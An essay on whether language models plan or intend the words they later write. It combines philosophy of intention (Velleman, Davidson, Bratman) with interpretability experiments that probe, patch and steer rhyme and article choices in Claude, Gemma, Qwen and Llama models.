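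When a woman raises her arm, her brain predicts the signals that her muscles and joints would send if the arm were already up. This prediction is false, because the arm is hanging at her side. Reflexes in the spinal cord then contract her muscles until the signals match the prediction. Her brain has to briefly give little weight to the signals from the hanging arm. Otherwise it would correct the prediction and the arm would stay where it was.

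Active inference shows how one kind of state could both predict an outcome and bring it about. On this account, the brain revises some predictions to fit the evidence, but when it discounts the evidence against a prediction, the body moves to fulfil it. Calling a state a "prediction" therefore doesn't tell us which role it has. The predicted feeling of a raised arm also differs greatly from Mira's belief about Saturday. Like the motor representations that Butterfill and Sinigaglia describe, the predicted feeling can guide a movement without serving as a premise in her reasoning about where to buy bread.

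Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that language models largely fit the theory but lack a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects. There is a small loop within a single text, since each new token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. However, the standard procedure for generating text doesn't calculate a prediction error. If a state at the line break forecasts "rabbit" and the line ends in "habit", no step compares the two. A future-word representation could still help make itself true, but only by changing the probabilities of the words that follow.

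### The chance that a line ends in "rabbit"

To see what a forecast of the last word would be about, we can write down the chance it is trying to estimate. This chance follows from the probabilities that the network gives for each next token. Let x be the text up to the line break, w the last word, and z any text that could come between them. Then

Pr(w | x) = Σ_z Pr(z | x) · Pr(w | x, z)

For every possible middle of the line, the formula multiplies the chance that the model writes that middle by the chance that w then ends the line, and it adds up the results. The chance of a middle is a product with one factor for each of its tokens: Pr(z | x) = Pr(z₁ | x) · Pr(z₂ | x, z₁) · … All of these are the sampler's probabilities, so they depend on its temperature.

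In the simplified example below, with invented numbers, the line has only three possible middles.

| Middle of the line | Chance of this middle | Chance that "rabbit" then ends the line | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| His hunger was like a starving | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| He fled across the field just like a | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Stealing carrots was his daily | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.70, so the line has a 70 per cent chance of ending in "rabbit". A real model has far too many possible middles to list. Gemma-3's vocabulary allows more than 10³² sequences of just six tokens. Researchers can instead estimate the chance by running the model many times from the same first line and counting how many runs end in "rabbit".

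The model doesn't have to calculate this sum to write the line, since each forward pass only has to produce probabilities for the next token. The 70 per cent chance would exist even if no internal state represented it, just as two coin tosses have a 25 per cent chance of giving two heads without the coin representing anything. If a state does represent the 70 per cent, we can ask what that state contributes.

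### Two systems with the same forecast

Imagine two systems, Gauge and Rudder, that both start from the carrot line. At the line break, each has an internal state that gives "rabbit" a 70 per cent chance and "habit" 30 per cent. In Gauge, the computations that choose the words work directly from the first line and never use this forecast. In Rudder, those computations do use the forecast, so that, for example, a high value for "rabbit" makes "starving" more likely. Both systems write the same lines equally often, a probe can read the same forecast from each, and over many runs the forecast exactly matches how often each word ends the line.

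If someone changes the forecast for "rabbit" to 10 per cent, Gauge still ends 70 per cent of its lines in "rabbit", so its forecast becomes wrong. In the ideal case, Rudder's forecast stays right because the change also lowers the share of its lines ending in "rabbit" to 10 per cent.

Let F(q) be the share of lines that end in "rabbit" when someone sets the forecast to q. The forecast is accurate whenever F(q) = q. For Gauge, F(q) is always 0.7, so only a forecast of 0.7 is accurate. For the ideal Rudder, F(q) = q, so any forecast would be accurate. Many systems would probably fall between the two. If F(q) = 0.35 + 0.5q, for instance, lowering the forecast from 0.7 to 0.1 would reduce the share from 0.7 to 0.4. The forecast would influence the line, but it would still be accurate only at 0.7.

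The ideal Rudder has what Velleman calls epistemic freedom. Since any forecast would come true, accuracy can't explain why it forecasts 70 per cent and not 10. Mira's reasons for going to the bakery provide the missing explanation in her case, but the explanation for Rudder's forecast might be only that carrots and rabbits often occur together in the text it learned from.

Language models already make self-fulfilling predictions of a trivial kind. Suppose a model gives "be" a 90 per cent chance after "To be or not to". If it is reading a text that someone else wrote, this is an ordinary forecast, and the writer may have chosen a different word. But if the model is writing and the sampler uses its probabilities unchanged, "be" has a 90 per cent chance because the model gave it one. The network performs the same calculation in both cases. Only the connection to the sampler makes the prediction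 self-fulfilling, and that is hardly enough to make it an intention.

An experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows how a forecast can come to direct a text without any decision at the start. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 short articles from an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both, even where they conflicted. The articles didn't say which kind of author had written them. When the trained network wrote new articles, 31 per cent fitted the first kind of author, 33 per cent fitted the second, and the rest fitted only the third. A probe of the network's state at the fifth token identified a new article's kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy. Setting the initial state to the average for the first kind of author led the network to write that author's statements 89 per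 cent of the time, so the state influenced the text as well as summarising it.

Andreas points out that a language model doesn't start out committed to any particular set of beliefs. Each sampled token adds information about what sort of author would write such a text, and the model's later predictions depend on that information. If something similar happens with rhyme, a model could start by forecasting "rabbit" and "habit" equally, sample "starving" by chance, and then make a strong forecast of "rabbit" that shapes the rest of the line.

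Rudder's 70 per cent also differs from the doubts of the man with the carbon copies, who is trying to make ten copies and is unsure whether he will succeed. Rudder's other 30 per cent belongs to "habit", and Rudder's forecast promotes "habit" to that extent as well. A person in this position would be more like someone still undecided between two endings than someone who has chosen one and doubts that she can reach it. Setiya's weaker requirement allows an intention to come with less than full confidence, but it doesn't mean that a forecast which promotes both words according to their probabilities is a choice.

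Cognitivism also rules out counting a state as an intention if it steers without predicting. Suppose researchers stop the sampler from ever choosing "rabbit". If Rudder's state is an expectation, and the system has information about the ban, its 70 per cent should fall to zero. Marušić and Schwenkler accept that people must make a similar adjustment: someone who learns that an action is impossible has to weaken or revise her belief that she will do it. A state that kept pushing towards "rabbit" however much information the system had about the ban would be more like a thermostat setting. It might have a directive function, but a cognitivist would have no reason to call it a belief, and therefore none to call it an intention.

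For a cognitivist who follows Harman or Setiya, then, an accurate forecast of "rabbit" is an intention only if it also helps bring "rabbit" about. Velleman would also require Rudder to form the expectation because forming it leads to an ending that Rudder in some sense wants, and the expectation would have to represent itself as having that effect. If Rudder forecasts "rabbit" only because carrots and rabbits go together, its forecast is like the insomniac's belief, whose effect is not part of why he holds it. Training might supply a substitute for the desire, but a probe that reads "rabbit" from the state can't show that it did. The probe can't even show whether the model is a Gauge or a Rudder, which depends on whether changing the forecast changes the line.

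## Whether changing the represented word changes the word written

Gauge and Rudder differ in whether changing the state would change the end of the line. To test this in a real model, researchers keep the first line the same, change the state to represent another word, and let the model continue.

Since the sampler draws at random, the test has to compare probabilities. Let x be the first line, h the state at the line break, and h′ the same state altered to represent "habit". The effect of the change is

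E = Pr("habit" | x, h′) − Pr("habit" | x, h)

If the state has no effect on the word written, as in Gauge, E is zero. In the ideal Rudder, raising the forecast for "habit" from 30 to 90 per cent gives E = 0.6. The first line has to be the same in both terms of E because the state and the ending both depend on it. If the experimenters rewrote the first line instead of changing the state directly, the state and the ending could both change even in Gauge.

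### How a word can be readable but have no control

A probe can predict the ending from a trace of "grab it" that the model never uses, in which case changing the trace would not change the ending.

A language model is trained only to predict the next token, so it is not obvious why it would carry information about later words. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In the first, called pre-caching, the network computes something because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the next token. In the second, called breadcrumbs, what helps most with the next token also happens to help with later ones. After "Where did", for example, a model may represent that the sentence is a question because this helps it predict "you" or "they" as the next word, and the same information helps it predict the question mark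 at the end.

The two explanations correspond to different parts of the training signal. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce its prediction errors. Let ℓⱼ be the error at position j and θᵢ the parameters as the network uses them at position i. The computation at position i can affect the errors at that position and at all later ones, so the overall adjustment is based on a double sum:

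∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇_θᵢ ℓⱼ

The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction. Those with j > i change what the network computes at one position to improve its predictions at later ones. Only these later-position terms encourage pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained models without them, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much worse those models were.

The first test used an artificial task that was hard to do without pre-caching. A small network read a series of random numbers. At each step it usually had to repeat the current number, but with probability p it had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. The practical method is to compute the function for each number as it arrives and store the result. When p was 0.01, the error was 0.096 after ordinary training and 1.10 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for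 a network that always answers zero. At that value of p, a stored result has a 0.99¹⁰ chance, or about 90 per cent, of never being needed. Ordinary training can therefore lead a network to prepare results that usually go unused.

In natural language, small models such as GPT-2 lost little from myopic training, which is evidence for breadcrumbs. The loss was not negligible in the larger Pythia 2.8B. All these models are now old and very small, so the most useful finding for current models is that pre-caching increased with size.

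Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A network uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation that is useful at some positions also runs at others where it isn't needed. They studied this in a small network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello and also represents squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. On their measure of influence, circuit sharing contributed between 2.9 and 9.9 to the representations of these squares, and pre-caching between 0.6 and 3.1. A representation of a rhyme could also appear at the line break because computing rhymes is useful elsewhere.

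We can't tell from how a representation arose whether the model uses it. A later forward pass may use information that an earlier pass computed for its own next-token prediction, and may not use information that an earlier pass stored for later.

A model can also leave a readable state unused when it clearly needs the information in it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later, on average across a thousand texts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the lens showed the word "Spanish", whatever the task. The researchers then replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the pattern for "French". When asked to name a famous author in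 the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers found the same contrast across eight passages.

The "Spanish" that the lens could read controlled the model's answers to questions but did not keep the text in Spanish, so the model must have had information about the language in some other form. A probe could mislead us about rhyme in the same way, by finding "rabbit" in one state while the model relies on another.

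### The couplet experiments on Claude

Besides suppressing "rabbit" in the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues tried to make Claude 3.5 Haiku end the line with "green", a word it had shown no sign of considering. They took a feature for "green" from another poem, which responds to the word in many contexts, even when it is misspelt. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated "green", at one token position at a time, and measured how the probability of the last word changed.

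The intervention worked only at the line break. It had no effect near the end of the line, just before the model writes the last word. If the "green" feature only made the model more likely to write "green" next, we would expect it to work better there. The original "rabbit" and "habit" features were also active only at the line break, so the inserted word had its effect where the model's own candidates occur.

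To test whether this held beyond one couplet, the team inserted the representation of either "rabbit" or "green" for a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The model generated the whole line again each time, so the words before the ending changed too.

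Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light", so the inserted word overrode the poem's rhyme scheme. One of the published examples for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature sometimes represents the animal rather than the exact word. Even so, 70 per cent is far above chance, since hardly any of these poems would otherwise have ended in "green" or "rabbit". The evidence comes from two inserted words in a single model.

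### The same test in open models

Ma and Rui ran their patching tests on open models with five pairs of first lines, such as the pair ending in "fright" and "fear", and generated 20 second lines for each pair. The table gives the share of second lines that took on the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the state in every layer at once.

| Model | New rhyme after replacing the state at the last word of the first line | New rhyme after replacing the state at the line break |
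|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Replacing one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differs from the others. In its early layers, the state at the last word controlled the rhyme. Around layer 30, that state's effect dropped sharply, and the state at the line break controlled the rhyme instead. The effect of the line-break state peaked at layer 33, where replacing it produced the new rhyme in 63 per cent of lines. This figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of first lines, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent.

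In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the state at the last word in the later layers still changed the rhyme, even though probes could already decode the old rhyme at the line break in those layers. This is good evidence that the models did not use the information at the line break to choose the rhyme.

Ma and Rui also traced how information about the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Attention in each layer consists of many units called heads, each with its own weights for the other tokens. Ma and Rui ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word of the first line. The top three gave that word 95 per cent or more of their attention. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none, but replacing the top five produced the new rhyme in 46 per cent of lines.

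They then isolated the path through these heads. They changed only the state at the last word, recorded what the five heads then passed to the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This produced the new rhyme in 57 per cent of lines, about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole state. Randomly chosen heads never produced it, and adding more heads to the five weakened the effect. The 90 per cent figure is uncertain, again because there were only five pairs.

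In these experiments the new ending had to rhyme with "fear", but the researchers didn't choose the word. When one line ended in "appear", the inserted state may have represented only the required sound, just as a poet can decide to rhyme with "fear" before deciding on "appear". Ma and Rui therefore show control over the rhyme, whereas the experiments on Claude come closer to showing control over a particular word.

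*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's result in two much smaller open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt was a four-line verse whose third line ends in "about" and whose fourth line, "And found a hidden passage", lacks its last word. Jacopin suppressed the features for words like "about" and activated a feature for "around", one token position at a time. The probability that the next word would be "around" rose to 46 per cent at one position and stayed at roughly 5 in 100 million at all the others.

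The first version of the paper, from April 2026, presented this as a replication of the planning site in Claude. A note added in July corrects that claim. In these models, the intervention works at the last token of the prompt, directly before the missing word, and has no effect at the line break.

With this correction, the experiment doesn't show that a state several steps before the word controls it. At the last token, the model has only one word left to choose, and Jacopin had selected the features by how closely their output matched particular words, so activating "around" there predictably made "around" more likely. The result fits the finding of Nainani and colleagues that Gemma-2-2B improvises its rhymes. Even at the last token, the effect was usually small. Of 136 combinations of prompt and inserted word in Gemma, 95 had their greatest effect there, but only nine gave the inserted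 word a probability of at least 10 per cent.

Jacopin also reports that six other methods, including patching, failed to redirect the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, and concludes that, of the methods tried, only interventions on features can do so. But in those six tests, a method succeeded only if it made one chosen word the most probable next word. Ma and Rui accepted any word with the new rhyme, and they changed the state at the end of the first line. By that standard, patching works in many open models, and Maar and colleagues found that steering does too. The six methods may therefore have failed because of where Jacopin intervened and what counted as success.

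Jacopin describes the models as "committing" early, meaning that later layers of the network don't reverse what earlier layers computed. This is different from keeping to a choice of word while writing a line.

### Words held in newer Claude models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also tests a couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the model's representation, the line ended in "morning light".

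This tests whether the model holds a word before writing it, but it is a single example. The researchers made the swap at every token position, so they can't attribute the new ending to the state at the start of the line. The swap may have changed "fight" to "light" only when the model reached the last word. The change from "coming" to "morning" is stronger evidence that the model held the word in advance.

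They tested other kinds of held word more systematically. In one experiment, they prompted the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer", and when they swapped it for "rugby", the model wrote "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most probable answers 88 per cent of the time. Some success was to be expected, because the lens selects patterns by their effect on the model's output. The experiment also concerns a word that the model is about to write.

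Another experiment put more text between the state and the word. The researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in it, and activated the pattern for "lightning" while it read this message. The model began its reply as usual and said "lightning" only when it came to name the thought. In most trials, it reported the planted word. A state can therefore control a particular word much later in the text without making the model say it at once, although here, as with "green", the researchers planted the word themselves.

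All the models in these experiments are older or smaller than the leading models in use in late 2026, and size alone isn't enough to extrapolate the results to those models. Only the largest Gemma-3 model showed control at the line break, but Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large and didn't show it, so differences in design or training must matter too.

### Whether steering reveals a plan or installs one

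Inserting "green" into Claude may show only that the model can write towards a given word, not that it had one in mind before the insertion. Similarly, a poet who is improvising may well end her line with "rabbit" if someone whispers it to her, whether or not she already had a word in mind. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, but insertion worked in 70 per cent of their sample. If the two groups of poems were similar, insertion probably worked in some poems where the researchers would have found no plan with their tool.

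An effect that appears only under a strong intervention may be weak evidence about what happens in an ordinary run. In a separate experiment on opposites, the same team had to activate an inserted feature at six times its natural level to change the model's answer.

Suppressing the "rabbit" feature gives better evidence. If the feature had no effect on the ending, the line should still have ended in "rabbit" when the team turned the feature down, but it ended in "habit", the model's other candidate. Suppression could also change the ending by disrupting the network, but then we would expect a clumsy or unrhymed line rather than the second candidate. It is reasonable to conclude, at least for the carrot couplet, that the state had some control over the ending before anyone intervened.

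Ma and Rui's method supports a different reply. The model had computed each inserted state itself while reading another first line. The same procedure had almost no effect at the line break in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, so inserting a state is not enough to create control. Later parts of the network must also use the information at that position. They do in Gemma-3-27B, and it would be odd if they used an inserted state but not the one the model computes without intervention.

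Still, inserting the state creates a situation that never occurs in ordinary text, with one rhyme at the last word and another at the line break. To test whether the line break also influences the ending in ordinary runs, Ma and Rui suggest causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace a state with others that should be equivalent if their explanation is right. For example, if the line break matters only for its rhyme, replacing its state with one from any other line with the same rhyme should leave the rhyme of the ending unchanged.

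### Whether the state causes the word in the right way

Even if every doubt about installed plans were settled, the state could still cause the ending in a way that has little to do with intention. Donald Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that he could do this by loosening his grip. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally.

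The climber's state of mind has counterfactual control over the outcome, because he would have held on if he had not wanted to be rid of the weight. But he did not let go intentionally, so counterfactual control is not enough for intentional action, in a model or in a person. The man who trembled when he meant to signal to his accomplice is similar, but he had already formed an intention, whereas the climber may never have decided anything.

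Something similar to the slipping hands could happen in a language model. Activating "rabbit" might disturb the network so much that it tends to produce a common word. Or it might make rabbits the topic of the poem, so that the word appears at the end only because it has to appear somewhere. The line about the "timid hare" would fit this second explanation.

One common answer to the problem of deviance is that the outcome must depend on the details of what the person has in mind. The climber's hands would have slipped in the same way whether he was thinking of letting go at once or after a count of three. The endings in the couplet experiments do depend on such details. Inserting "rabbit" or "green" usually leads to an ending with that word, and inserting a state from a line that ends in "fear" leads to a rhyme with "fear". Ma and Rui's control runs, which used zeros or an unrelated state,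 show that disturbance alone doesn't explain their results. A change of topic doesn't explain them either, since it was the rhyme that changed.

This answer is not sufficient for the human cases. Suppose a second climber reads the first one's mind and prises his fingers open in exactly the way he was thinking of opening them. The fall matches his thought in every detail, but it is doubtful that he dropped the man. We could exclude this case by requiring the cause to work through the person's own abilities. It is harder to say what that would mean for a language model, because the sampler, which is outside the network, helps choose every word even in an ordinary run.

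Davidson despaired of stating exactly how a want and a belief must cause an action. But in his example, the climber's thought sets off the slip and then has no influence on how his hands move, and we can look for that kind of influence in a model. If the state at the line break only triggered an ending, it would be like the climber's thought. A poet who has chosen "rabbit" also picks the earlier words so that "rabbit" will fit.

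## Whether the represented word guides the words before it

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal state, the carrot line changed from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the ending changed too. If the state had controlled only the last word, the line would have become "His hunger was like a starving habit", with the earlier words still suited to a rabbit.

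On Bratman's account, an intention also prompts a search for means, as when Mira looks for a lift after the buses stop. In a text, the means are the words that lead up to the represented word, and the represented word guides them only if it shapes which ones the model writes. For example, a model that represents "elephant" as its answer should first write "an", not "a".

A state could change the chance that a line ends in a given word by changing how likely the model is to write each possible middle, Pr(z | x), or how likely the word is to follow a given middle, Pr(w | x, z). Only the first kind of change can be guidance. In the earlier example with invented numbers, "habit" ended 30 per cent of the lines. The table shows what could happen if a state that represents "habit" changed only the probabilities of the middles.

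| Middle of the line | Chance that "habit" then ends the line | Chance of this middle before the change | Chance of this middle after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| His hunger was like a starving | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| He fled across the field just like a | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Stealing carrots was his daily | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The share of lines ending in "habit" rises to about 80 per cent, even though the model completes any given middle exactly as before. But a state could also change the middles without making "habit" more likely, for example by replacing "His hunger was like a starving" with "He nibbled at it like a hungry". An experimenter therefore has to check both whether the earlier words change and whether the new ones make the represented word more likely.

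### Steering towards a rhyme or an answer

Maar and colleagues build both checks into their definitions. In forward planning, a model creates a representation that encodes properties of a later goal word, and in backward planning it uses this representation to generate the words in between. They call planning successful if the representation helps cause the goal word and if the words in between make that word more likely.

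They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For the rhyme experiments, they collected 1,050 first lines, 105 for each of ten rhyme sounds. They calculated the steering vectors from 85 lines per sound and tested them on the other 20, generating a second line 50 times for each. They steered at only one token, near the end of the first line, so any later change had to come from the altered state at that token.

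In all but the weakest models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model rhymed correctly. The words before the rhyme changed too. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether such changes help, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. Nothing in the remaining text indicated that the word should rhyme. One second line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If its earlier words were chosen to fit the ending, a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" should produce "trick" or a word that rhymes with it more often than it would after lines written for other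 rhymes. All 23 models restored the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

This is good evidence that the second line contains words that favour its rhyme, but those words may be only the last few. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but make a large difference to the next word only at some positions, usually late in the line. In one example, steering changed the continuation of "And stood for years, enduring" from "every trick" to "sun and rain", so the guidance covered a three-word phrase. Once the model has written "sun and", "rain" is an obvious next word with or without a rhyme.

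The steered state may also represent only a sound to rhyme with, rather than a chosen word. In most of the models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line, where the state has to contain that word's sound anyway. Steering there may just change the sound that the second line has to match. Most of the models that Ma and Rui tested also continued to depend on that word while writing the second line, so they could be getting the required sound from it without representing a particular rhyming word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between two particular words, "light" and "night", they changed the chance of a word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. These couplets give clearer evidence that a required sound guides the line than that a particular word does.

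Their experiments on question answering do concern particular words. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that suggest one or the other. Steering the models from "elephant" towards "whale" before they began to answer made them write "an" less often and "a" more often. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. When a question strongly suggested one noun, however, steering produced the other noun much less often than a question about that other noun would have.

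The steering might have changed only the article, which would then have limited the choice of noun. A small experiment on Gemma 3 27B tests this possibility with verbs. Each prompt contained a question, such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the start of an answer, "Now there". For this question, steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of runs and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers simply added "is" to the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so the change of verb did not cause the change of number.

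The keys question was unusually favourable, though. Across all the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "1" only 9 per cent of the time. Steering from 1 towards 3 changed "is" to "are" in 53 per cent of runs but never changed the number, so the state that determined the verb in those runs can't have been the one that determined the number.

### A target without means

Hanna and Ameisen also require a representation to cause both the later word and a context that suits it. They give "The capital of Texas is Austin" as an example where the context doesn't count. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", but it would write "is" before any other city too, so "Austin" does not guide the choice of "is".

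The researchers gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". The five models they studied in detail, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all wrote "a" more than 80 per cent of the time when it was required. Only the largest did as well with "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a". Some such failures occur even when a model has worked out the answer. In a counting task, small models found the right number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

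The models' features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Turning off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct. This makes sense if models write "a" by default and the coming noun matters mainly when the default is wrong.

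The "accountant" feature seems to promote "an" mostly through other features rather than directly. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted it while holding all the others fixed, the effect largely disappeared. They also argue against the possibility that the model stores "an accountant" as one long word, because the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", which is hard to regard as a single word.

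The mechanism is inconsistent, however. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model wrote the feminine "la" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that required it, and intervening on the few noun features that the researchers found had little effect. Chinese uses measure words, which work like "head" in "four head of cattle". In a test with only ten sentences, replacing the features of one upcoming noun with those of another produced the measure word for the second noun in 20 per cent of cases in the smallest model and up to 52 per cent in larger ones.

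The couplets gave a different result. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and activated those for a new one. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time; without steering, they rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling alone would explain.

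The researchers then removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one that the model had written without steering and one that it had written with steering. They had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line. If steering had led the model to prepare for that rhyme, the rhyme should have been more likely after the steered line.

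The steered state changed the middle of the line without making it better suited to the new ending, so it looks like a target without a means of reaching it. Similarly, if Mira decides to go to the swimming pool instead of the bakery, she might leave home by a different street that takes her no closer to the pool. Her decision has changed her route, but the new route is not a way of carrying out the decision.

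The models' internal workings suggest why. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen models write most of the second line with little reference to the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features become active that direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model retrieves the sound to rhyme with. When the researchers activated these features too early, the models rhymed more than two tokens sooner.

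In some exceptions, a word influenced a short phrase before it. A feature for "night" helped to produce "in the night", and when the researchers activated a feature for "dream" in simple children's stories, the output sometimes included "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10 per cent of the steered outputs contained the word, made sense and had a context adapted to that word.

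### Planning and improvisation in code

Nainani and colleagues developed a procedure for deciding whether a model plans or improvises in a given case. A feature has to meet two criteria to count as planning. First, the words it promotes most strongly must include one that the model will write later. Second, suppressing the feature early must remove that word from the output and also change the next token and at least one other token before the word. If the feature makes a difference only immediately before its word appears, the model counts as improvising. The researchers leave a case undecided if the word is already in the prompt or if suppression produces nonsense.

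Besides the carrot couplet, which Gemma-2-2B improvised, they examined 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left 36 unclassified. With so many unclassified, these counts are weak evidence of how common planning is, but they show that the same model can use both strategies on similar tasks.

In one of the planning cases, the program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. The code for this ends in "x[1]", because Python counts from zero. A feature that promotes "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma that precedes the sorting rule. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program no longer sorted by the second item. The comma looks like a step towards the "1", since the rule can't be added without it.

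However, the second criterion requires only that the words in between change, not that they make the later word more likely. The earliest feature in this example was in the first of the model's 26 layers, where very little processing has happened. The feature might carry information about which item to sort by without being a choice of how to write the program.

The researchers also compared this model with the version from before its extra training to follow instructions. The earlier version solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for two incompatible continuations of a formula, and it wrote the correct formula when the researchers suppressed the features for the wrong one. Extra training may therefore help a model select a good target even if it could already represent targets.

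### Why the findings differ

Maar and colleagues report that the represented noun guides the choice between "a" and "an" in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, whereas Hanna and Ameisen find that Qwen needs about 14 billion to choose correctly with consistency. Most of this difference comes from what they measured, since steering can shift the balance between "a" and "an" even in a model that often gets the article wrong without it. Hanna and Ameisen also found relevant noun features in models that did badly. The prompts differed too. Maar and colleagues showed each model one example with "a" and one with "an", while Hanna and Ameisen gave a single random example, and about three-quarters of their nouns take "a".

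The results on couplets conflict more seriously. The choice of models can't fully explain the conflict, because Maar and colleagues tested Qwen-3 models too. They remove the first line and stop steering, so only the words of the second line can favour the rhyme, whereas Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue to steer. That steering might be strong enough to force the new rhyme after either middle, which would hide a modest benefit from the middle that better prepares for it. The test by Maar and colleagues, however, can't distinguish a line built around its rhyme from one that merely ends in a phrase like "sun and rain".

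Both sets of results are consistent with limited guidance, in which open models adapt only the last few words before a rhyme to fit it. Claude 3.5 Haiku may adapt more of the line, since suppressing "rabbit" changed it from the fourth word onwards, but few examples have been published.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to make models prepare for later words. If a model fails to predict "an" in a training text, the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant" without being penalised for preparing poorly. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it has written itself and has to continue from its own mistakes. If Hanna and Ameisen are right, models with more reinforcement learning may guide their wording towards words further ahead than these open models do.

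### Whether "an" is a means to "elephant"

Choosing "an" for "elephant" has some of the structure of means and ends. The article comes first, it depends on the noun, and it helps to bring the noun about by making "whale" ungrammatical. But a model could reproduce this pattern just by learning which words occur together. A well-trained model gives "an" a probability equal to the combined chance of all the phrases that could begin with it:

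Pr("an" | x) = Σ_v Pr("an" followed by v | x)

If descriptions of financial record-keeping are usually followed by "an accountant", the right probability for "an" after such a description is high. The people who wrote those texts chose "an" because they were about to write "accountant", but the model only has to predict that "an" comes next.

Simple word counts can sometimes match an article to the noun that follows it. *Tabula nearly rasa* (2019) tested whether a neural network preferred the correct article in German phrases, and compared it with a program that picked whichever article had most often preceded the same phrase in the training text. When the article stood directly before the noun, the counts matched the noun's gender about as well as the network did. In a similar test of grammatical case, the counts did no better than chance once other words came between the two.

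Newer models do more than store pairs of words. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied three small open models and found a single direction in the models' representations of words that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from words beginning with a consonant sound. They located the direction using only words whose spelling matches their sound, yet it also correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university".

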